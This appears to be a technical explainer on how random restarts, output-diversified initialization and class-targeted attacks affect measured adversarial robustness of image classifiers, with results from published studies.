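Only the last column isolates the effect of restarts. The number of steps and the step size both change between the first and second columns, so the falls there cannot be attributed to either one alone. For logit squeezing on MNIST, robust accuracy fell 31.6 points with the new step settings and another 34.0 with restarts. For adversarial training, the falls were 2.5 and 4.7 points. Of the images that had survived a single strong run, restarts fooled the network on 87% under logit squeezing but only 5% under adversarial training.

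The drop in accuracy might be divided differently between restarts and larger steps if the two were increased in another order. Mosbach and colleagues did not report 10,000 runs at the usual settings, and some of the images misclassified with larger steps might also have been misclassified with more restarts. A larger step probably helps for a similar reason as a new start. A black MNIST pixel may vary between 0 and 76.5, so two steps of 50 can cross its whole range, and a search that moves this far can jump over small bumps where a search in steps of 2.55 would stop.

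On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in robust accuracy came from changing the step settings. With the usual ten steps of size 2, a colour value can move by at most 20 within a range up to 32 wide, so many runs end before they reach the far side. Longer runs with larger steps lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 16.0% to 7.6%, and a hundred restarts then lowered it by only another 0.9 points. The contrast with MNIST can't be attributed to the datasets alone, because the MNIST networks were attacked with a hundred times as many runs.

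As in the invented population above, the single-run figure poorly predicts how much restarts will add. One strong run fools the logit-squeezing network on 61% of the MNIST images, but the attack had still failed on 5.0% after 10,000 runs. For each of those 50 images, 10,000 failures rule out only values of $p$ above about 0.03%, so some of them may still have adversarial examples that PGD could find.

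Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on the clean logit pairing network for each of the first 16 MNIST test images. Above a loss of 2.30, the model must be wrong. For some images, the loss passed 2.30 only from a good starting point. Mądry and colleagues had run essentially the same experiment on a differently trained network, with the opposite result. Counting only the runs above 2.30 underestimates $p$, because runs that end between 0.69 and 2.30 may also have fooled the model.

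Plots of the loss in a plane through the original image support the same conclusion. Around many MNIST images, the clean logit pairing network has numerous separate peaks, each of which can trap a run. Such a landscape suggests that the robustness may be false but does not prove it. The MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing and no adversarial training has a peak at the original image, so a run that started exactly there could not increase the loss by following the gradient. This network still had 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 runs, slightly more than the adversarially trained network. Mosbach and colleagues could not say whether this was real robustness or whether the loss landscape just made gradient attacks even less effective.

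They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on thousands of randomly altered copies of the image. One run of SPSA left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, well below the 70.6% left by PGD at its usual settings. When an attack that uses only outputs beats a white-box attack, evaluators usually suspect gradient masking. But SPSA also beat the usual PGD on the adversarially trained MNIST network, leaving 92.9% accuracy compared with 95.2%, and a single PGD run with better settings lowered accuracy slightly further, to 92.7%. Because a badly tuned white-box attack can produce the same pattern as masking, an evaluator has to tune the steps before drawing a conclusion.

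Restarts also changed some rankings. On MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training appeared to raise robust accuracy by 1.1 points after one strong run, but to lower it by 2.3 points after 10,000 runs. That loss is only 23 of the 1,000 test images, so it is suggestive at best. The reversal was much larger on Tiny ImageNet, where Kannan's released network led the adversarially trained one by 6.3 points at the usual settings and trailed it by 12.7 at the end, although the new step settings alone had already put it behind.

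### Milder falls on CIFAR-10

The logit-squeezing result is an extreme case because that network had almost no real robustness. In networks with more real robustness, robust accuracy falls less as restarts increase, and the drop is harder to measure.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, then tuned it on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. It kept 57.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, 11.6 points more than the best earlier adversarially trained network. With 100 steps, accuracy was still 57.2%. In an independent attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, Marius Mosbach reduced it to 52.9%.

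Mosbach used only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so part of the fall may come from the choice of images. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.5 points. The 4.3-point fall is too large to be chance alone, but the true effect of the restarts could plausibly be anywhere between one and seven points. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that their network still scored 7.1 points higher than the earlier one, but the earlier network had faced only the weaker attack, so the comparison favours it.

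More steps and more restarts evidently find adversarial examples for different images. An evaluator who had only lengthened the runs from 20 to 100 steps would have seen a change of 0.2 points and might have concluded that there was nothing left to find. Longer runs bring each search closer to the top of the hill it started on, but they don't help with an image whose adversarial examples lie on another hill.

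Another CIFAR-10 network from 2019, whose developers had added 500,000 unlabelled images to its training data, lost much less accuracy. They attacked it with runs of 40 steps and recorded the accuracy after every second restart. It was 62.7% after two runs, 62.5% after four, 62.4% after eight and 62.3% from fourteen to twenty. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 points between five runs and twenty, while repeating the whole attack changed the result by about 0.05 points, so the decline is real but tiny. Step size mattered slightly more. In runs of 20 steps, the best and worst of three step sizes differed by 0.5 points.

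The two CIFAR-10 results may differ partly because 1,000 runs can find much rarer errors than 20 can. If each run has a probability $p = 0.005$ of finding an error on an image, 20 runs catch about 10% of such images, while 1,000 runs catch more than 99%. If two networks had the same share of these images, one tested with 20 runs would show a nearly flat curve, while one tested with 1,000 would lose several points of accuracy. The developers of the second network warned that far more steps or restarts could lower its accuracy further. The second network may also have had fewer such images.

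By 2023 the top networks on RobustBench were already well ahead of both of these, and later networks differ from them in size, training data and architecture. The old curves are useful mainly as evidence of how restarts affect measured robust accuracy, and a current model may not show the same drop of 0.2 or 4.3 points.

### Why restarts stalled on one dataset and not on the other

Gowal and colleagues used more uniform restarts than most researchers, on networks that already had public scores. They tuned PGD for each network and compared it with attacks that choose the loss differently. The last column of the table gives the accuracy against all their attacks combined, where an image counts as fooled if any attack succeeds.

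| Network | Public score | Tuned PGD, small budget | PGD, 1,000 steps × 180 runs | PGD, 1,000 steps × 1,800 runs | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's MNIST network | 89.62% | 89.03% | 88.49% | 88.21% | 88.18% |
| Mądry's CIFAR-10 network | 45.21% | 45.18% | 44.51% | – | 44.03% |
| TRADES CIFAR-10 network | 56.53% | 54.05% | 53.70% | – | 53.05% |

The small budget was 100 steps and 50 runs for the MNIST network and 20 steps and 10 runs for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the same budgets used for their public scores. For the TRADES network it was 50 steps and 20 runs. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that gives up some accuracy on unaltered images for robustness.

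On the MNIST network, tuning alone lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Increasing the number of 1,000-step runs from 180 to 1,800, with nothing else changed, lowered it by another 0.28 points, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. Restarts eventually came within three images of the combined result.

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with 180 long runs also lowered robust accuracy more than PGD with a small budget, by 0.67 and 0.35 points. These gains are about as large as on MNIST, but they needed 900 and 180 times as much computation, and some of them may come from the longer runs. PGD still fell short of the combined result by 0.48 points on Mądry's network and 0.65 on the TRADES network. When Gowal and colleagues increased the number of 200-step runs on CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy levelled off. An attack that aims at each wrong class in turn found most of the errors that PGD had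 missed, with the same amount of computation.

This fits the earlier argument that runs from random starts mostly repeat one another when a network is almost linear within the ball. In a less linear network, the gradient depends on where the run starts, so each new run has a real chance of ending at a different point.

Gowal and colleagues checked this by measuring how linear the networks are. Around each of ten test images they drew a hundred random points in the ball, computed the gradient of every logit at each point, and counted how many independent directions the gradients spanned. In a perfectly linear network, the gradient of a given logit would point the same way at all hundred points. The CIFAR-10 networks were much closer to linear than Mądry's MNIST network.

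A comparison within MNIST makes the linearity explanation more convincing because it keeps the dataset fixed. Gowal and colleagues trained two more networks, one as large as Mądry's and one much smaller, and found that the smaller one was more linear. They gave ordinary PGD and the class-by-class attack equal computation. Ordinary PGD with 180 restarts was stronger on the two large networks, lowering robust accuracy to 88.49% on Mądry's and 91.98% on their own, compared with 88.89% and 92.96% for the class-by-class attack. On the small network, ordinary PGD was weaker, at 74.13% compared with 73.56%. Three networks are a small sample, but the results fit the linearity explanation.

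The size of the ball probably matters too. The MNIST limit is 0.3 of the full pixel range and the CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, or about 0.03, so the MNIST attacker can move almost ten times as far from the original image. A network that appears nearly linear over a short distance may be clearly nonlinear over a longer one.

The conjecture that restarts would find little more has held up reasonably well on Mądry's own networks, where Gowal's hardest attacks lowered the public scores by only 1.4 points on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. It fails badly for logit squeezing on MNIST, where the first strong run missed more than a third of the images that PGD eventually fooled.

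### Restarts against a model that answers at random

Everything so far assumes that the model gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. Some defences add random noise inside the network, so the answer can change from one try to the next. Repeated attacks on such a model can produce errors that the attack did not cause.

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) defend a network by adding random noise 100 times to the internal features it computes from an image and classifying each noisy copy. The model answers with the most frequent class, but if fewer than 33 copies agree on a CIFAR-10 image, it rejects the image and gives no answer. Addepalli and colleagues point out that the model is likely to reject even an unaltered image at least once if someone submits it often enough.

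The arithmetic is the same as for restarts, with $p$ replaced by the model's own error rate. Addepalli and colleagues estimate a 0.45% chance of a wrong class on an image that the model supposedly classifies correctly. If an image really had that error rate, the chance of at least one error would be 36% in 100 independent tries and 99% in 1,000. An attack with ten runs of 100 steps that checks the label after every step makes 1,000 tries, so it would "fool" the model on nearly every such image even if it never changed a pixel.

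For a randomized model, measured robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on the true value, and it falls toward zero as the number of tries grows.

Addepalli and colleagues avoid this by drawing one set of noise vectors in advance and using it for every attack on an image. The model then behaves like a deterministic one, and a restart can succeed only by finding a better adversarial image. With the noise fixed, ten restarts of 100 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.61% to 54.57%. An adversarially trained network without randomness stayed at 53.92%. Both accuracies are calculated from all answers, ignoring rejections.

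With fixed noise, the attacker can fit the change to those particular 100 vectors, and the resulting image may not fool the model under other noise. A sensible check is to retest each successful image with fresh noise and count it only if the model usually gets it wrong.

The other remedy is averaging, which has to cover the final check of whether an attack succeeded as well as the search. Expectation over transformation steadies only the gradients that guide the attack, so chance errors still accumulate if the evaluator counts a single unlucky answer as a success. Using more noisy copies per answer makes each answer steadier, which reduces these errors. On Addepalli and colleagues' network, accuracy was 54.0% without gradient averaging and between 54.4% and 54.6% with averaging over 10, 50 or 100 draws, so noisy gradients were not protecting it.

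An evaluator can also measure how many "successes" come from chance by submitting the unaltered image as many times as the attack submits altered ones.

### Restart checks in 2025 and 2026

In some recent papers, researchers use restarts to check a comparison they have already made with a weaker attack. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary transformer networks with a variant whose attention mechanism subtracts one map of relevant image regions from another. Their main results averaged the attack success rate over several runs. As a check, they also attacked each input from three random starts. Success rates rose on all four image datasets, and the variant was still at least as vulnerable as the ordinary networks when the changes to the images were small.

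Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and a single attack fooled the one-layer variant on 85% of CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. A few restarts can find little more on such a network. Three runs can support the claim that one design is more fragile than another, but they are weak evidence of how robust either design is.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applied the same kind of check outside image classification. Four agents move on a small grid, and a shared neural network chooses each agent's next move from a view of the surrounding cells. The attacker slightly alters these views, and the score is the share of agents that reach their goals. Ahmed ran a ten-step PGD attack from five random starts per episode and reported the lowest success rate, which was 3 to 8 points lower than with one start. The ranking of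 the three networks did not change. At a perturbation limit of 0.20, the undefended network scored 72.5%, and the two defended ones scored 79.2% and 82.5%.

If the lowest success rate is the worst of five overall rates, it understates what five restarts can do. An attacker who keeps the best result for each episode would stop both an agent that fails only in the second run and one that fails only in the fourth, but no single run's rate includes both failures.

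The attack itself is a larger problem. At the same limit of 0.20, a single full-size gradient step brought the undefended network down to 2.5% in Ahmed's main test, while ten smaller steps from the worst of five starts left it at 72.5%. The longer search is therefore probably badly matched to the task. One possible reason is that it maximizes the error in each separate move, whereas the score depends on whether the whole team gets stuck. Five restarts changed the result by a few points and did not reveal this much larger weakness. Ahmed acknowledges that stronger attacks might lower the figures and does not present them as a true worst case.

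## Output-diversified initialization

Uniform restarts stall on nearly linear networks because the starting points differ in their pixels but give almost the same logits, so most runs head for the same wrong class. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) proposed spreading out the logits of the starting points instead. Before each run, *output-diversified initialization* (ODI) takes a few gradient steps that push the logits in a random direction, and the attack starts from the resulting image.

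### The method step by step

The attacker first draws a uniform start $x^0$ from the perturbation ball, as before. The attacker also draws one random weight $w_i$ for each class, with every number between −1 and 1 equally likely. The image then moves uphill on the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_i w_i\, z_i(x^k)\big)\Big)$$

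Tashiro and colleagues take two of these steps with step size η = ε, then run PGD or any other white-box attack from the result. Each restart repeats the procedure with a new uniform start and new weights.

This is the PGD update, except that it maximizes a randomly weighted sum of the model's outputs instead of the loss. If the weight for "truck" is 0.9 and the weight for "cat" is −0.6, the steps tend to raise the output for "truck" and lower the output for "cat". The weights don't depend on the correct label, so the correct class gets a positive weight in half of all draws, and the steps may then push the image toward the correct classification.

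Two steps of size ε are enough to cross the ball, so any value whose gradient has the same sign in both steps ends at the edge of its range. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, the same as a step of PGD.

### An example with three classes

The invented model from the discussion of low success probabilities shows what the two steps can do. The change δ runs from −1 to 1, and class 0 is correct. With $z_0$ fixed at 0, the other logits are

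$$z_1 = -0.2 + 0.1\,\delta, \qquad z_2 = -1.4 - 1.5\,\delta.$$

Suppose the uniform start is δ = 0.3. As before, an ordinary run from there follows class 1 to the right end and fails.

Now suppose that ODI draws $w_1 = -0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.6$. (The weight $w_0$ has no effect here because $z_0$ is constant.) The slope of the weighted sum is

$$0.1\,w_1 - 1.5\,w_2 = -0.03 - 0.90 = -0.93,$$

so uphill is to the left. One step of size 1 takes δ from 0.3 to −0.7, and the next would take it to −1.7, which the projection moves to −1. There $z_2$ is 0.1, above the correct class, and the model is wrong before the ordinary run has even begun. A draw of $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -0.2$ gives a slope of +0.35 instead. ODI then moves to the right end, and the run fails.

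Reversing the signs of both weights reverses the slope, so half of all draws lead left. Each run therefore succeeds with probability 0.5, compared with 0.125 for uniform starts, and a 95% chance of finding the error takes 5 runs instead of 23. If the same effect is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, uniform starts almost never succeed, but ODI still succeeds half of the time because a gradient step moves every value in a useful direction.

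### How far apart the starts are

Tashiro and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, drew ten starts for each of 100 images, and measured the average distance between the logits of different starts. It was 0.38 for uniform starts and 6.41 for ODI. Two ordinary PGD steps from uniform starts raised it only to 0.43. PGD steps evidently do little to spread the starts out, because every run climbs the same loss and so moves the logits in much the same way.

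An earlier version of the paper also gives distances between the images themselves. Two uniform starts were 1.42 apart in straight-line distance, as expected for independent draws, and two ODI starts were 2.18 apart, only about 1.5 times as far. The gradients of the loss at different uniform starts were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for ODI.

Much of this variety disappears during the attack. After 20 steps of PGD, the average distance between the logits of different runs was 1.09 with ODI, still nearly double the 0.57 without it. That difference can matter because a run succeeds if it ends even slightly past the decision boundary. Tashiro and colleagues attacked one test image 100 times. The uniform starts all had a margin loss near −1, and most of the runs from them ended with a loss below zero, while ODI found adversarial examples.

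### Results

In their main comparison, Tashiro and colleagues gave both methods 20 runs and the same number of steps per run, with the two ODI steps counted in the total. They attacked Mądry's networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained network for ImageNet. All attacks used the margin loss.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, uniform starts | Robust accuracy, ODI |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
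| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The CIFAR-10 difference, about 160 of the 10,000 test images, is substantial. With uniform starts, Gowal and colleagues had needed 180 runs of 1,000 steps to reduce the same network's accuracy to 44.51%. ODI reduced it slightly further with 20 runs of 20 steps, 1/450 of the computation. Another group reported a similar gain in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020), where adding ODI to PGD raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 1.8%.

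Tashiro and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that ODI gained so little on MNIST because the MNIST network is less nonlinear than the others. Gowal's measurements, described above, indicate the opposite, since Mądry's MNIST network was clearly less linear than the CIFAR-10 networks. It seems more likely that uniform starts already lead to different places on a strongly nonlinear network, which leaves less for ODI to add. The settings may also matter, because the MNIST ball is wide and steps as large as its radius explore it crudely.

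With more computation and tuned settings, ODI lowered accuracy to 44.00% on CIFAR-10 and 88.13% on MNIST. Gowal's best single attacks had reached 44.03% and 88.21%, differences of three and eight images. The CIFAR-10 result took 20 runs of 150 steps, one-sixtieth of the computation Gowal's attack used. ODI does not account for all of this saving, because the tuned attack also had its own step-size schedule, which began at ε and shrank tenfold twice during the run.

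The method needs little tuning on CIFAR-10. Tashiro and colleagues tried ten combinations of step count (2 to 16) and step size (ε/8 to ε), each with enough total movement to cross the ball. The average robust accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%. For MNIST, however, their tuned version used 50 steps of 0.05 instead of two steps of 0.3.

One ODI run can be worse than one run from a uniform start. Tashiro and colleagues saw this on several networks, though ODI did better after a few restarts. A run from a uniform start usually moves toward the closest wrong class, which is a sensible first target. ODI replaces that target with a random one, so an evaluator who can do only one run has little reason to use it.

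Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran the widest test of ODI by another group in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They attacked 47 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), using four runs of 25 steps from each kind of start. ODI gave lower accuracy on all 47, by a median of 0.9 points. Accuracy under ODI was within a point of accuracy under AutoAttack, which needs far more computation, on 43 networks and slightly below it on two.

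The results on the other four networks look quite different. On a network trained with interpolation, for example, accuracy was 66.72% with uniform starts, 49.35% with ODI and 36.45% under AutoAttack. On one trained with a regularization penalty, the figures were 52.77%, 19.73% and 1.35%. ODI found many adversarial examples on these networks that uniform starts had missed, but AutoAttack found many that ODI missed.

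### Diversity or steering

Output-diversified initialization may work because its starting points are diverse, as the name suggests, or because the random push on the logits steers each run toward a particular wrong class. Gowal's class-by-class attack had already shown that such steering helps. The two explanations are hard to separate because any set of weights that are not all equal favours some classes over others.

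An appendix by Tashiro and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They kept the two starting steps but replaced the random weights with +1 for one chosen wrong class, −1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and changed the chosen class from run to run. These starts are less varied than those of ODI, because every one of them moves away from the correct class. Followed by PGD, they did slightly better:

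| Dataset | Starts aimed at one wrong class | ODI |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.95% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 42.2% | 42.3% |

Steering alone therefore produces the whole gain over uniform starts. Tashiro and colleagues think steered starts do better here because steering already makes some of the progress the attack would otherwise have to make.

Tashiro and colleagues got a different result with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. On ImageNet, the average size of that change was 1.32 with ODI and 2.30 with aimed starts. Aimed starts also did worse than uniform starts, which had averaged 1.56 in the earlier version of the paper. They take this as evidence for diversity, but the reason may be simpler. Ten runs can aim at only ten of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, and many of those may be hard to reach. On MNIST, ODI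 and aimed starts gave nearly the same result.

Liu and colleagues ran ODI 50 times per image on 11 networks and averaged the random weights from the successful runs. The averages would be close to zero if the weights didn't matter, but they were not. On some networks, the correct class had a negative average weight and the class the model ended up predicting had a positive one, as steering would produce. On others, one or both signs were reversed, and Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those networks.

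They then built an attack that learns the favourable signs from its first run and uses them in later ones. As a control, they reversed all the learned weights. On the seven networks without obvious masking, the learned weights lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 points compared with ODI, and the reversed weights raised it by 0.01 to 0.37. These differences are small, and even the reversed weights worked much better than uniform starts. On one of the seven networks, the reversed weights left 53.59% accuracy after 150 steps per image, while uniform starts left 54.29% after 500. The control still has random weights on most classes, so its runs move toward a variety of wrong classes.

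The direction mattered far more on the four networks whose weaknesses AutoAttack had exposed. Reversing the weights raised accuracy by 13 points on the interpolation network and 15 on the regularized one.

For PGD on ordinary adversarially trained networks, ODI seems to work mainly by sending different runs toward different wrong classes. This helps because the attacker doesn't know in advance which class the attack can reach. With ten classes, a given class has a one in ten chance of getting the largest weight in each draw, so it has about an 88% chance of being favoured above all others at least once in 20 restarts. An attack that aims at the nine wrong classes in turn covers them all in nine runs. More varied starting directions also went with more successful starts in *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

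### What a flat restart curve shows

Many papers on defences report robust accuracy as the number of restarts increases and treat a nearly level curve as a sign that the attack has converged. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) do this in *MemLoss* for a defence that trains on adversarial images saved from earlier rounds. Their CIFAR-10 network had 52.23% accuracy after one run of 40 steps, 51.94% after five runs, 51.86% after ten and 51.82% after twenty. Raising the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 0.13 points. They conclude that the attack is near its full strength and that the gradients are not masked.

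This inference can fail, as in the three-class example. With the effect spread over 3,072 colour values, uniform starts almost never succeed, so the restart curve is flat from the first run. But ODI fools the same model on the same image in half its runs. The success probability per run depends on the attack as well as the model, and a different start or loss can raise it from nearly 0 to 0.5.

Mahdi and colleagues' results contain a milder case. Their main network trained for 70 epochs, while the restart curve comes from a network trained for 50, so the two aren't exactly comparable. The main network's accuracy was 52.97% under five restarts of 40-step PGD, 50.89% under 40 steps with the margin loss, and 49.79% under AutoAttack. If its restart curve was as flat as the 50-epoch network's, more restarts would have lowered the first figure by a few tenths of a point, while AutoAttack lowered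 it by more than three points. The restart check doesn't distort their main claim, because they use AutoAttack for their headline comparison.

Tashiro and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, from six published CIFAR-10 defences that are all variants of adversarial training. UAT and RST add unlabelled images, Free and YOPO reduce the computation needed for training, and metric learning adds a penalty on distances between the network's internal features. *Feature scattering*, by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, trains on images altered to shift those features rather than to raise the loss on the correct label.

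| Defence | 1 uniform run | 20 uniform runs | 20 ODI runs | Fall from more uniform runs | Further fall with ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% | 0.70 | 4.50 |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% | 3.20 | 16.97 |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% | 0.66 | 2.27 |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% | 0.63 | 1.98 |
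| Free | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% | 0.80 | 2.19 |

In every row, switching from uniform starts to ODI lowered accuracy by at least twice as much as adding 19 uniform runs had. The ranking also changed, with feature scattering falling from third of the six after 20 uniform runs to last after 20 ODI runs.

Even 39.52% overstated the robust accuracy of feature scattering. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 36.62% in Liu's test, and Liu's own attack lowered it to 36.31%. Therefore, at least 23 of the 59.69 percentage points left after one uniform run were images with adversarial examples inside the ball, but the next 19 uniform runs found adversarial examples for only 3.2 points. If all of these images had the same success probability, it would be about 0.8% per run, and a 95% chance of fooling the model on a given image would take nearly 400 runs. The probabilities surely vary, and many are probably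 below 0.8%.

The fall of 3.2 points on the uniform curve was a warning sign, because it is four times the next largest in the table. UAT is more worrying for someone who relies on the curve. Its fall of 0.70 points is similar to those of metric learning, YOPO and Free, but ODI lowered its accuracy by another 4.50 points, about twice as much as it lowered theirs. The restart curve for RST, discussed earlier, levelled off at 62.3%, but Liu's attack later lowered its accuracy to 59.42%.

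Other papers rely on similar evidence. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, trained a network without any attack, by smoothing its training labels and adding noise. Its accuracy under attack was 64.58% after one run of 100 steps and 64.32% after ten runs. Label smoothing is closely related to logit squeezing, and it took thousands of restarts to expose the weakness of Mosbach's logit-squeezing network, so a drop of 0.26 points over ten runs is weak evidence of robustness. One of the paper's results also looks wrong. A smaller, adversarially trained network scored 36.29% after one run and 36.8% after ten, although extra runs can only lower the expected accuracy. A rise larger than chance allows is usually due to a mistake in combining the runs or a typing error.

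Some evaluators draw the same conclusion about attack steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the runs in AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 to save computation, on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and that more steps add little on robust ones. This reasoning is partly circular, because the only evidence that an image is robust is that the attack failed on it. The shorter attack may still be good enough to rank networks tested with the same settings.

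A restart curve is most useful when it falls, because a steep fall proves that the single-run figure was too high and takes no new code to discover. A level curve shows that more runs of the same kind would be a poor use of computation, but the true robust accuracy could still be one point lower or twenty. Drawing a second curve with ODI or another loss is a better test of convergence and takes no more computation than the first. Agreement between the curves still doesn't prove convergence. On one network in Liu's test, uniform starts, ODI and AutoAttack agreed to within 0.04 points, but Liu's attack then gave a figure 0.39 points lower.

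### ODI beside newer attacks

Recent comparisons rarely run ODI on its own, but other attacks still use it. Liu's attack, which uses ODI for its first run, placed first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 contest on attacking defended models.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 of the top networks on RobustBench and left ODI out of their main comparison. Their own attack begins at a uniform start and changes the loss instead, maximizing the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. In the first part of a run, the attack maximizes only one term of this loss, either raising the wrong class's probability or lowering the correct one's. Like ODI, this stage moves the image somewhere useful before the main search, but it uses the correct label.

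Three networks seem to appear in both Liu's and Xie's studies, judging by their architecture and identical accuracy on unaltered images, so the results can be roughly compared. Both studies used about 100 steps per image, but Liu split them into four runs and Xie used a single run.

| Network (accuracy on unaltered images) | PGD, uniform starts (Liu) | ODI (Liu) | Xie's attack | AutoAttack (Liu / Xie) |
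|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (91.10%) | 66.75% | 66.06% | 65.95% | 65.88% / 65.89% |
| CIFAR-100 (69.15%) | 38.64% | 37.41% | 37.20% | 36.88% / 36.89% |
| CIFAR-100 (63.56%) | 35.95% | 34.98% | 34.74% | 34.64% / 34.68% |

Xie's attack beats ODI by 0.1 to 0.2 points on all three networks. The AutoAttack results of the two studies differ by at most 0.04 points, so this small lead is probably real. ODI had already closed most of the gap between uniform starts and AutoAttack, and a better loss closed a little more without any restarts.

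Xie and colleagues paired their attack with each of the others in turn on the CIFAR-10 networks. The most effective addition was a version of APGD that targets one wrong class after another. It found adversarial examples that the new loss had missed, lowering robust accuracy by up to another 0.52 percentage points.

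## Other ways to vary or reuse a run

ODI picks a random mixture of classes for each run. An attacker can instead choose the class for each run deliberately, or reuse information from earlier in the search, such as the best image so far, the distance to the closest error, or the directions that worked on other images. Runs that share information are not independent, so the formula $(1-p)^R$ no longer applies.

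### One wrong class per run

The class-by-class attack that Gowal and colleagues ran against uniform restarts is called *MultiTargeted*. Each run still begins at a uniform start, but the loss changes from run to run. In place of the margin loss, the run climbs the lead of a single wrong class $t$ over the correct class,

$$L_t = z_t - z_y,$$

and the next run takes the next wrong class. Any wrong label counts as a success, whichever class the run was aiming at.

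In the invented three-class model, a run aimed at class 2 climbs $-1.4 - 1.5\,\delta$, which has the same slope everywhere, so the run reaches the error at the left end from any start. A run aimed at class 1 goes to the right end and fails. Two runs, one aimed at each class, are therefore certain to find the error, whereas uniform starts needed 23 runs for a 95% chance and ODI needed 5.

The same argument works for any model whose logits are linear within the ball. The lead of class $t$ is then $a_t \cdot \delta + b_t$, where $a_t$ is a fixed gradient and $b_t$ the lead at the original image. The margin loss is the largest of these leads, and its highest value in the ball is

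$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t \neq y}\,(a_t \cdot \delta + b_t) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(a_t \cdot \delta + b_t).$$

Ordinary PGD works on the left-hand side, where the start decides the outcome, as in the V-shaped example. MultiTargeted works on the right-hand side, where each run climbs a single even slope with one highest level. With $C$ classes there are $C-1$ such slopes, so $C-1$ runs (nine for CIFAR-10) always find the worst point, and fewer are enough if an early run succeeds. The proof holds for any convex set of permitted images, including all the perturbation balls discussed here.

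On such a model nine failures would also prove that the image is robust, which uniform restarts can never do.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them. When the set of permitted inputs is not convex, either attack can be better, and Gowal and colleagues give two toy examples in which shifting the original input slightly changes which attack wins. A network that is strongly nonlinear within the ball can have the same effect.

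With 180 runs of 1,000 steps each, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD. On the TRADES network, the figures were 53.07% for MultiTargeted and 53.70% for PGD. PGD had an advantage in this comparison, because Gowal and colleagues tuned its optimizer, loss and step size for each network but used one setting for MultiTargeted. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, a single MultiTargeted run per class did better than hundreds of ordinary PGD runs. On his MNIST network, PGD was still ahead after 1,800 runs of each attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

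Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet would take 999 runs, so there they targeted only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Targeting two classes was enough to beat ordinary PGD with the same computation on all three networks they tried. Of these, the network with extra noise-removing layers looked more robust than its plain counterpart under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

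Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, repeated the comparison on 45 networks with a different loss. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when a model is extremely confident, and a defender can produce that confidence by multiplying all the logits by a constant. Their *difference of logits ratio* divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so the constant cancels out. They ran the attack with this loss from five random starts, then ran a targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image.

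The nine targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks outside MNIST. The median reduction was 2.5 points, and on three networks it was more than 11. One of these was feature scattering, whose accuracy fell from 48.96% to 37.29%. The extra compute of nine runs over five can't explain a fall this large, because 19 extra uniform runs lowered the same defence's accuracy by only 3.2 points in Tashiro's test. The targeted runs also gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, although nine targets are a small fraction of the wrong classes there. The reachable class is evidently often among the few that the model ranks highest.

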